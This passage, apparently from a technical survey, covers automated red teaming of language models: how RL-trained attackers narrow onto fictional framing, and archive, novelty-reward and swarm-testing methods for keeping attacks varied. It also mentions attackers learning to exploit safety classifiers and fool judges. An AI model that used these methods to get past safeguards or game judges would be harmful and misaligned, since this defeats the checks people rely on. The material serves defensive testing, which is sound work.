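| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

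The entropy bonus improved variety slightly but lowered the success rate by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacker's text incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy steady but did not change the dominant strategy.

In the samples that Bullwinkel and colleagues read, the attackers trained with OPEFO or no remedy nearly always set the request in a thriller or crime novel. The attacker trained with the entropy bonus also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses. Every version still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting, so a defender that learned to recognize requests hidden this way would probably stop most of the attacks.

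### Measuring how much variety remains

In Tava's first study, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds. In every round, the attacker was updated twice, each time using attacks on 96 goals, and then the defender was updated once. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks.

After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals that it had not trained on. An encoder turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar content had a small distance between them. If d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on goal b after u updates, attack diversity retention is

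ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the goals. A value of 1 means that the attacks on each goal are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 updates, which gives a retention of 0.60. Because the measure compares only attacks on the same goal, a wide range of topics can't inflate it.

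Tava also drew separate sets of attacks after rounds 4, 8 and 12. First-attempt success here is the share of the 26 goals on which the first attack worked against the original defender:

| Run | Retention, round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | Round 12, matched for length | First-attempt success, start to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% to 58% |
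| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% to 77% |

By the end of training, each attacker could break all 26 goals within eight tries. A tester who counted only the goals broken would have seen steady improvement and no sign of narrowing.

The final 95% confidence intervals all lay below 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for calling an attacker less diverse. These intervals are somewhat optimistic because Tava decided to stop training after seeing earlier measurements fall below that threshold. The size of the decline and the agreement between runs are better evidence than their exact bounds.

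### Longer attacks and changing families

Part of the decline came from length. The trained attackers wrote longer attacks, averaging 1.16 to 2.07 times the starting length, and this encoder placed long attacks closer together even before training. To adjust for this, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three length bands, compared trained and untrained pairs within each band, and weighted the bands by their share of the untrained pairs. This reduced the measured decline from 37–39% to 28–32%. The adjustment is rough because the longest band had no upper limit and, during the second half of training, held at least 92% of the trained pairs in two runs.

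The mix of attack families changed too. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Format changes, such as asking for a translation or a list, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%. A program labeled each attack by matching it to the nearest of seven short descriptions, so an attack that combined two strategies got only one label.

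Hypothetical framing made up 79% of the final successes in run 1 but 32% in run 3, where three other families made up between 17% and 30% each. Yet both runs had a retention of 0.63. Attacks can therefore grow more alike within each family while the families stay fairly balanced. Counting families alone would have missed most of the change in run 3.

### Training with a fixed defender or smaller steps

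A defender that keeps learning could cause the narrowing by blocking attacks until only a few still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with three training arms of 24 attacker updates each. In the co-trained arm, the defender learned as before. In the frozen-defender arm, it never changed. In the half-step arm, the defender learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved.

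| Arm | Retention after 12 updates | After 24 | After 24, adjusted for length | Success rate after 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 0.68 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 0.57 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half step | 0.995 | 0.705 | 0.84 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The success rates cover all eight attacks on each of the 26 goals, again against the original defender.

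The attacker narrowed earlier against the frozen defender, so a learning defender isn't necessary for narrowing. By the end, the frozen and co-trained arms were too close to tell apart. The 0.40 gap in retention after 12 updates probably overstates how much a learning defender helps keep the attacker varied, because the new co-trained arm was unusually varied. The three runs of the first study also had learning defenders, and their retention at that point was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Chance also contributed to the gap, since retention already differed by 0.16 after the second update, even though both arms had used identical settings until then.

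Halving the learning rate appears to preserve variety mainly because the attacker learns more slowly. When Tava compared checkpoints with success rates between 40% and 50%, average retention was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 in the half-step arm and 0.68 in the frozen arm. Each figure comes from four checkpoints at most, but the half-step attacker had clearly lost variety by that point. Training methods are best compared at equal success, because an attacker that has learned little will usually look diverse.

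### Where the narrowing starts

Tava then checked each stage of the training loop, including records from the three earlier runs. The successful attacks were already more alike than the full pool at the first update. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the average distance between successful attacks on a goal was smaller than the average distance between all valid attacks on the same goals. In the new arms, the distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all valid attacks.

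Attacks that resembled earlier successes were also more likely to succeed. For each attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update. The new attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when that earlier attack had worked than when it had failed. The advantage was about the same in every arm, and it didn't shrink noticeably just after the defender had learned.

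The attackers' openings became much more uniform. In the co-trained arm, the most common four-word opening began 7 to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11, and 83 to 88% in the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. The gap is modest, but each update can build on it. The results of a standard comparison of three-word phrases barely changed over the run, because attacks that share an opening can still differ in most of their other phrases, so a builder should count openings separately.

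The evidence supports other explanations less well. Each update trained the attacker on a random sample of at most 512 attacks, but that sample was as varied as the pool it came from. A few very large updates may have given the frozen arm a head start, but the half-step arm narrowed even though all its updates were small.

The success-only reward is probably the source of the narrowing. Some attacks have an advantage from the start, and the reward makes attacks like them more common in the next batch. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw similar narrowing with graded scores that also covered coherence and faithfulness to the goal, so the problem is probably the lack of any reward for being different rather than the 0-or-1 score itself.

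This does not yet prove cause, because Tava never changed the reward. Each arm also had only one random seed, and both models were fairly small. A single classifier judged every attack, so some attacks could have an advantage because of a bias in that classifier instead of a weakness in the defender. Tava also did not measure whether an update raised the probability of the particular attacks that had just succeeded. In the three earlier runs, families that were over-represented among the successes showed little or no tendency to grow at the next update (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). A direct test would change only the reward, repeat the training with several seeds, and check whether retention rises at the same level of success.

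### Stronger and more varied opponents

Other teams have had better results with defenders that learn. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic from a list of 35. When both roles learned, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

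The attacker trained alone was also supposed to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrote them, but it did so only about 60% of the time. Its attacks may therefore have narrowed partly because it abandoned the assigned request for one that worked more reliably. Training against a defender that also learned was not enough to keep attacks varied, since self-play without private reasoning before each answer produced the least varied attacks. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) also reports that attacks became more varied overall when attackers and defenders trained together, although not steadily.

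Tava's defender may have been too weak an opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 small steps, and late in the co-trained arm, 57 to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded against it. The attacker probably gained little from changing its usual strategy because that strategy kept working.

OpenAI had a similar problem in preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, where training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, made the strategies more varied. OpenAI trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that broke one did not always work on the others. The attacker had apparently learned to look for each defender's weakness. A builder who can run several target models should therefore include defenders that fail in different ways, because defenders that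 share a weakness would reward the same attack.

### Choosing which attacker to keep

A more successful attacker can provide worse training data for a defender. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompt injection attackers trained with GRPO. Against the agent model Qwen3-4B, the attacker from *PISmith* broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the agent on each attacker's successes and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack. Under the strongest, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5% of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

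The test had only 40 tasks. In three similar comparisons, with another agent or training method, the results differed by one or two tasks, and one comparison favoured PISmith. The experiment shows that an attacker with a higher success rate can't be relied on to produce a more robust defender, but it doesn't show that such an attacker usually produces a less robust one. Both attackers also stopped covering new strategies early in training. Each had a safeguard meant to keep its text varied, but the attacker could satisfy it by rewording a familiar strategy.

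Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training their defender once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. The defender still failed on 24.0% of prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written in a different style, compared with 4.7% on the standard set HarmBench. They suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain this weakness.

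For finding many kinds of failure, an earlier version of the attacker may be more useful than the final one. After eight updates in Tava's co-trained arm, the attacker could break 92% of the test goals within eight tries, and its retention was 1.105. After sixteen more updates, its success rate had risen to 100% and its retention had fallen to 0.552. These figures come from one run on 26 goals, so eight updates isn't a general rule. A builder can save the attacker after every update, plot retention against success, and run several saved versions on the same target. The early versions will need more tries for each success, but they are more likely to use families that the attacker uses less after further training.

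## Keeping the search varied with archives and novelty rewards

Saving early versions of an attacker preserves variety that training would remove, but it doesn't steer the search toward more variety. An archive does this by changing which attacks the search keeps, and a novelty reward does it by changing which attacks the training reinforces.

### How an archive works

Most archives for attackers follow MAP-Elites, a method that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The builder chooses a few features of attacks, divides each feature into categories, and creates a cell for every combination of categories. Each cell stores the best attack found so far with that combination. The search repeatedly picks a stored attack at random, mutates it, tries the new attack on the target, and labels the new attack's features. The new attack takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring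 attack.

Take a grid of four topics (fraud, malware, privacy and hate speech) and three families (fictional framing, role-play and format change), which has 12 cells. The judge scores attacks from 0 to 1, and three seeds fill the first cells: fraud with fiction (0.6), malware with a format change (0.3) and privacy with role-play (0.2). The next four steps might go like this:

| Step | Parent | New attack | Score | Score already in cell | Result |
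|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, fiction | Malware, fiction | 0.5 | Empty | Kept |
| 2 | Malware, format | Fraud, fiction | 0.4 | 0.6 | Discarded |
| 3 | Malware, fiction | Malware, role-play | 0.1 | Empty | Kept |
| 4 | Malware, role-play | Privacy, role-play | 0.7 | 0.2 | Replaces it |

The archive then looks like this:

| | Fiction | Role-play | Format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | | |
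| Malware | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Privacy | | 0.7 | |
| Hate speech | | | |

Five of the 12 cells are full (42% coverage). The sum of the scores, called the QD-score (for "quality-diversity"), has risen from 1.1 to 2.2. The best attack's parent scored 0.1 and its grandparent scored 0.5. A search that kept only its best attack would have discarded both.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use this method to attack language models. Its main grid has ten topics and ten attack styles, such as role-play, misspellings and false claims of authority.

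Rainbow Teaming changes MAP-Elites by choosing the destination cell before the mutation and telling the mutator, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, which topic and style to write in. It favours cells with low scores. Under its exponential rule and settings, a cell that scores 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.9. A filter then removes the new prompts that share too much wording with their parents, about 24% of the total.

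A new prompt replaces an old one if a judge model compares the target's answers to both and picks the new prompt's answer as more harmful. The team also tried using scores from the classifier Llama Guard to decide replacements. That version did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so it had partly learned to exploit the classifier. It also nearly stopped improving once its prompts reached the maximum score.

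After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archived prompts successful against two Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that survived in the archive, not all attempts. With batches of 16, a run generates 32,000 candidates and makes up to 224,000 model calls.

The archive did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cell. In a separate test on trivia questions, the full method filled 97% of the cells and writing from scratch filled 90%. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 specific harmful behaviours, using the same mutator model for both. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR elicited 11 with 2,000. A stricter classifier counted seven for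 Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR.

Fine-tuning on the archives also made a model more resistant to attack, but much less than replaying stored attacks suggested. After the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 12 archives, the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

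### Training several specialised attackers

Rainbow Teaming stores prompts but never trains the model that writes them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid to train four attackers. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 topics and 11 styles. Each attacker is a copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, and is assigned some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the system reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker writes most often.

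In each step, an attacker gets a topic c and a style s and writes an attack x. If the target answers y, the reward is

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

where r is the judge's harm score and the other two factors are the classifiers' confidence that the attack has the requested topic and style. Suppose an attacker told to use slang writes its usual role-play instead. Even if the harm score and the topic score are both 0.9, a style score of 0.1 cuts the reward to 0.08. The attacker therefore can't earn much by repeating one reliable style.

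The table shows results against Llama 3.1 8B. REINFORCE is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a later part of this section explains reward-proportional sampling. The last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled | QD-score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| Reward-proportional sampling | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
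| Supervised training with a requested cell | 75% | 64.0 | 0.55 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT outperforms the other two reinforcement learning methods because it fills more cells; its average score per filled cell is about the same as theirs. Much of the coverage comes from asking the attacker for a particular cell. An attacker trained to do this with supervised learning alone filled about as many cells as reward-proportional sampling.

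The comparison favours QDRT because, unlike REINFORCE and reward-proportional sampling, it trains on the grid used for scoring. Rainbow Teaming also started from the raw data, while the trained attackers started from examples that PAIR had already improved. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT's score fell to 96.2 and reward-proportional sampling's to 71.7. QDRT's lead therefore doesn't depend on one style classifier, but it could still depend on the choice of categories.

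### Evolving strategies instead of wording

Mitra's 2026 study evolves a short description of each attack, mainly a strategy and an encoding, and a template turns the description into a prompt. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. Changing the encoding in the description always changes it in the prompt, whereas a language model used as the mutation operator can ignore its instructions.

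The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7% of the archive, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. The best score was 1.0 on Devstral (a small coding model without dedicated safety training), 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's answers were ambiguous under every strategy, so the archive had no higher scores to build on.

The study has no baseline, so it isn't clear that evolution helped. A simple baseline would have been to use the same 900 tries (30 generations of 30 prompts) to test each of the 36 combinations of strategy and encoding 25 times. The mutation operator also can't produce a strategy that isn't on the list. Even its multi-turn strategy only imitates a conversation within a single message.

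### Rewarding attacks for being new

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a grid to encourage variety. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add a novelty reward to the usual training objective. In simplified form, the attacker maximises

R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) + entropy bonus − KL penalty

where R is the judge's score for the answer y. B₁ is higher when the attack x shares fewer word sequences with all earlier attacks, and B₂ is higher when its meaning is further from theirs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much novelty counts. This addresses an attacker's tendency to repeat its first few successes, because each repetition now earns less.

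The novelty rewards added variety that simpler changes did not. The entropy bonus alone made attacks slightly more varied in meaning but left the overlap in their wording unchanged. The token-level remedies in the previous section similarly failed to change the dominant strategy. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also gave less variety than the full method. On a text-continuation task, the attacker trained with the full method triggered about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On two instruction-following models it triggered more, probably because better exploration helped it find attacks that worked.

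The method also depends heavily on the judge. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, but the four examples in the main text look harmless, though the classifier used as the judge gave the replies toxicity scores of 51% to 94%. One example is a question about playing college football, to which the model replied that college football isn't a real activity. An attacker rewarded for both novelty and the judge's score can collect many different judging errors, so a second judge should check the successes.

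The builder also has to tune the novelty weights. If they are too high, the attacker can get more reward for writing unusual text than for breaking the target. B₂ measures overall meaning, so an attacker can raise it by changing the topic while keeping the same strategy.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) address that last weakness in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first generates many different goals, each with its own rules for judging success. The attacker then makes several attempts at one goal, sees its earlier attempts, and earns a reward for succeeding in a different style. Because the goal stays fixed, the attacker can't earn this reward by changing the subject.

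### When novelty rewards stop working

Comparing each attack with the whole history becomes less useful as the history grows. Suppose two attacks from the same family have a similarity of 0.9, two from different families have a similarity of 0.3, and novelty is 1 minus the average similarity to all earlier attacks. If the history contains 10,000 attacks that use fictional framing, the first role-play attack has a novelty of 0.7. After 100 role-play attacks, the novelty of the next one is still 0.694. The attacker can repeat role-play thousands of times before the reward falls much.

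*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares each attack only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With ten neighbours, the novelty of role-play in this example falls from 0.7 to 0.1 after ten attacks, so the attacker soon has to try something else.

*DiveR-CT* also changes how the attacker is rewarded for success. Ordinary training gives a higher reward to an attack with a harm score of 0.95 than to one with 0.70, even if both clearly broke the target. *DiveR-CT* treats success as a constraint, so the attacker has to keep its harm scores above a threshold and otherwise maximises variety. This reduces the incentive to perfect one kind of attack. However, many attacks may end up just above the threshold, where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

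### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the aim of training. It uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an attacker trained to maximise reward should always write the first, while one trained with a GFlowNet writes them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. A second training stage then uses the high-scoring attacks collected during the first.

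This approach addresses the search's tendency to collapse onto one attack when several work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of cells it filled was 12 to 17 percentage points higher than REINFORCE's on the three main targets, and its QD-scores were also higher.

But the proportions apply to individual texts, not families. If one family has 1,000 possible wordings and another has ten, all with the same reward, the first gets 99% of the attempts. To balance the families, a builder has to include them in the reward, as QDRT does, or request them by name.

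### Switching features off at random

Software testers have a way to vary a search that takes much less work. In *Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), each run leaves out a random subset of the features that test inputs could contain, typically chosen by a coin toss for each feature. The features might be arrays and pointers in a generated C program, or the operations in a sequence of calls.

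A stack shows why this helps. It is a data structure in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the last one added. Suppose the stack crashes when it has to hold more than 32 items. A tester that chooses pushes and pops with equal probability removes items about as often as it adds them, so only about one test in 370,000 causes the crash. If a third of the tests use only pushes, a third use only pops and a third use both, about one test in 16 causes it.

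Groce and colleagues tested 17 versions of five C compilers for a week, using one machine with every feature switched on and another with random subsets of the features. The random subsets exposed 104 distinct crashes, 42% more than the 73 exposed by the full set, even though only 24% of the tests with subsets crashed any compiler, compared with 48% of the tests with every feature. Some of the 104 may be the same bug in different versions of a compiler, but counting only the buggiest version of each compiler still gave 56 crashes for the subsets and 37 for the full set.

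Leaving features out helped because many features prevent some failures and cause others. Among the crashes frequent enough to analyse, pointers made some more likely and others less likely. Test length is also limited, so each feature included leaves less room for the others.

The two machines together found 120 distinct crashes, so the full set found 16 that the subsets missed. If a failure needs ten particular features, there is only a 62% chance that at least one of 1,000 random subsets includes all ten. Running the full set as well is a simple remedy. In *Alex David Groce's Publications*, Groce cautions that in later work on testing Python code, swarm testing often didn't help, though it was extremely effective when it did.

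For a chatbot attacker, the features can be attack families. In each run, the builder removes a random half of the families from the library and tells the model not to use the removed ones. Suppose a model uses fictional framing in 90% of its attacks and divides the rest evenly among nine other families, so each gets 1.1%. If half the runs exclude only fictional framing, the other half exclude nothing, and the model spreads the displaced attacks evenly, each of the nine families rises to 6.1% across all runs. The builder needs to check the labels because the model may use a banned family anyway.

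A second attacker model can write attacks that the first one can't or won't write, whereas swarm testing makes no new tests possible and only changes how likely each one is, as the blog post *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* points out. But different models tend to share their most common ideas, which swarm testing can exclude directly. Copies of one model add less than a different model does. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of GPT-2 attackers from two to eight on one target, coverage rose only from 96% to 98%. It therefore makes sense to try random subsets first and save a different model for the families or topics that remain empty.

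### What the grid doesn't record

The main objection to archives is that they protect variety only along the axes the designer chose. An archive organized by topic and style can be full even if every attack is a single English message of about the same length, or if the attacks are nearly identical. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed their similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording among the archived prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing effective prompts in several cells.

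More axes help, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Adding an axis for five languages turns a grid of 100 cells into one of 500. If the budget stays at 32,000 candidates, the average number per cell falls from 320 to 64.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with species, which are groups of similar prompts that form during the search. The search chooses parents by species. The designer no longer lists the categories but still has to choose how to measure similarity. Shelar and Desell compared two measures, distance in meaning and a model's prediction of whether each prompt implies the other.

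In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, one method put prompts in the same species if a chain of similar prompts connected them. When similarity was measured by distance in meaning, 1.7% of the prompts in species were off-topic. The share rose to 80.6% with predicted implication, because a few false links were enough to join unrelated topics.

They then ran each version of the full search ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The two versions that used chains both had a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without species. But the version based on implication put nearly all its grouped prompts in one species, and many of its highest-scoring prompts were variations on a few seeds. The version based on meaning kept its best species spread over many topics, but in every version the 50 best prompts became more alike during the search. The scores varied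 too much between runs to show which way of forming species was better.

An archive can't store attacks that its mutation operator never writes. This limits the original MAP-Elites, which fills an empty cell only when a mutation happens to land there. Rainbow Teaming and QDRT partly avoid the problem by prompting the model for a particular cell, which changes the distribution q(x′ | x). Suppose a model's mutations land in a certain cell once in 1,000 tries when the prompt doesn't specify a cell. If the search requests one of 12 cells at random and the model produces a matching attack half the time, it writes for that cell once in 24 tries, or about 42 times as often. If the model never produces a matching attack, the cell stays empty however long the search runs.

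Rainbow Teaming doesn't check whether the mutator wrote in the requested style, so a filled cell may hold an attack that belongs in another cell. The builder should therefore keep the log described earlier, which records the requests and the actual attacks, for each cell and not just for each topic, and use a separate classifier to label the attacks.

To test the choice of axes, the builder can label the archived attacks by a feature the search didn't use, such as language, length or number of turns. If nearly all the attacks fall into one category, the archive lacks that kind of variety, and the feature may be worth adding as an axis in the next run.

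### Choosing a method

The figures below come from different targets and judges, so they indicate the kind of trade-off rather than a ranking.

| Method | Main cost | Effect on success | Variety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Up to 224,000 model calls for 100 cells | Similarity filter lowers it from 99% to 92% | Topics and styles on the grid |
| QDRT | Training four attackers, about 48 hours | Similar average per filled cell to other trained attackers | Topics and styles on the grid |
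| Evolving strategies | Up to 900 prompts per target | No baseline | Listed strategies, encodings and lengths |
| Curiosity reward | Training, and tuning the novelty weights | Same or higher in the original tests | Wording and meaning, including topic |
| Multi-step reward | Training, and generating goals and rules | May fall if style counts for too much | Styles for the same goal |
| Success threshold | Training, and choosing the threshold | Gives up scores above the threshold | Whatever the novelty measure detects |
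| Reward-proportional sampling | Training, about 112 hours in Wang and colleagues' tests | Similar average per filled cell to REINFORCE | Different texts, with families unbalanced |
| Swarm testing | Almost none | Crash rate fell from 48% to 24% | Inputs that leave common features out |

A builder who can't train a model should start with random subsets of the library and an archive used to target particular cells. This needs no access to the attacker's weights, and anyone can read the resulting grid. For a builder who can train a model, QDRT's reward is a good choice when the important categories are known in advance, because it reinforces attacks that match the target the search has set. If the categories aren't known, a nearest-neighbour novelty reward with a success threshold is a better fit, provided someone regularly reads the attacks to see what kind of novelty the reward is producing.

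## Estimating what the attacker has missed

A full archive shows that the search filled every category its designer chose, but not how many kinds of failure it missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited sample, and software testers have borrowed their methods. Each method starts from a count of distinct finds, so the builder first has to decide when two successful attacks count as the same.

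### When two attacks count as one

Suppose one attack asks the shop's chatbot from the first section to translate its instructions, and another asks it to turn its staff guidance into a quiz. Both work because the chatbot protects the discount code in direct answers but not when it reformats text. The common measures of variety disagree about this pair:

| Measure | Verdict on the pair | Main weakness |
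|---|---|---|
| Distance between text embeddings | Different | Also responds to topic and length |
| Near-duplicates | Different | Paraphrases can fall below the cutoff |
| Family labels | Same, if both count as format changes | Depends on the list and the labeller |
| Distinct failures in the target | Same, because one fix stops both | Someone has to make the fix |

Tava used three of these measures on the same attacks. Attack diversity retention, the measure based on distance, fell by more than a third by the last checkpoint. Near-duplicates, which Tava defined as attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%. A tester who deleted them would have kept about four-fifths of the attacks and might have thought the remaining attacks were varied. The family labels came from the same encoder as the distances, so they were not an independent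 check.

Fuzzer users usually care about distinct failures, because hundreds of crash reports can come from one bug. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) measures this repetition with the effective number of defects,

B² / Σ b_d²

where B is the number of reports and b_d is the number that defect d caused. On the compiler TVM, a fuzzer found four defects, but their effective number was 2.1. The same formula works for attacks. If 400 successes come equally from ten families, the effective number is 10. If one family has 310 successes and the other nine have 10 each, it is 1.6.

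For chatbots, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups failures by the mitigation they need. A builder can approximate this by fixing one failure in a copy of the target and rerunning the other successful attacks. Attacks that stop working probably share its cause, provided the copy still answers harmless requests, since a fix that makes it refuse almost everything would also stop unrelated attacks. Embedding distance takes so little compute that a builder can monitor it throughout a search, but the estimates below require labels for strategies or failures.

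### The chance that the next success is new

The Good–Turing estimate uses the finds that have appeared only once. If n successes contain f₁ strategies that appear exactly once, the chance that the next success uses a new strategy is about

f₁ / n

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 successes, and 20 strategies each appear exactly once among them. The next success has about a 2% chance of being new, so the attacker needs about 50 more successes, on average, to find another strategy. If one attempt in ten succeeds, finding one takes about 500 attempts.

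The reasoning is short. If strategy i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n successes is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all strategies and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that a strategy stays unseen for n − 1 successes and then appears. The sum is therefore the expected chance of a new strategy after n − 1 successes. One more success can only lower that chance, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) simulated samples of 100 encounters with 20 bugs. The samples usually included every bug, but the estimate still averaged 0.6%.

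A single estimate can also be too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 successes, the true chance is within 16 percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence, so it could be as high as 18% when the estimate is 2%. The typical error is much smaller. A count of about 20 varies by about √20, or 4.5, from sample to sample, which makes 1% to 3% a reasonable range.

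Errors by the judge can matter more. The 1,000 successes took about 10,000 attempts, so about 9,000 attempts failed. If the judge wrongly accepts 0.2% of the failures, it adds 18 false successes. These may look unlike any real strategy, and could then account for nearly all of the 20 strategies that appear only once. The builder should read those 20 before using the estimate.

### Paths through a program as species

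*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species and each test input as a caught animal. Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance was below one in a million.

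AFL had found no crashes. Böhme counted a crashing run as its own species, so the first crash would have been a new species. The chance that the next input crashes the program therefore can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species. The chance of a new species is thus an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug.

A related formula estimates the total number of species. If S have appeared so far, f₁ of them once and f₂ twice, the total is about

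S + f₁² / (2f₂)

For example, if the 1,000 successes contain 60 strategies, with 20 appearing once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 80. The 20 missing strategies would share the 2% chance that the next success uses a new strategy, so each would make up about one success in 1,000.

Such totals are better read as minimums. In Böhme's experiment, the formula gives about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven estimators and found that fuzzers kept reaching new code after reaching the predicted total. In week-long runs on 32 programs, coverage clearly levelled off on only one.

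### The estimate describes one operator

Good–Turing predicts what more search with the same operator would find. Böhme limits his claims to inputs that AFL can generate by applying its mutation operators to its seeds. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android bug that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the bug has no effect on the estimate.

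The same limit can make a narrow attacker look thorough. In the first section's example, all 400 of attacker A's successes used fictional framing, while B had 40 successes in each of ten families. Neither had a family that appeared only once, so the estimate is 0% for both. That estimate is correct for A's own future successes, but B had already broken the same target with nine other families.

*NOVA* (2026) also points out that the estimate is the chance that the next success is new to the current sample, not to the team's whole archive. If 15 of the 20 strategies that appeared once were already in last year's archive, only five are new to the team, and the chance that the next success adds to the archive is about 0.5%.

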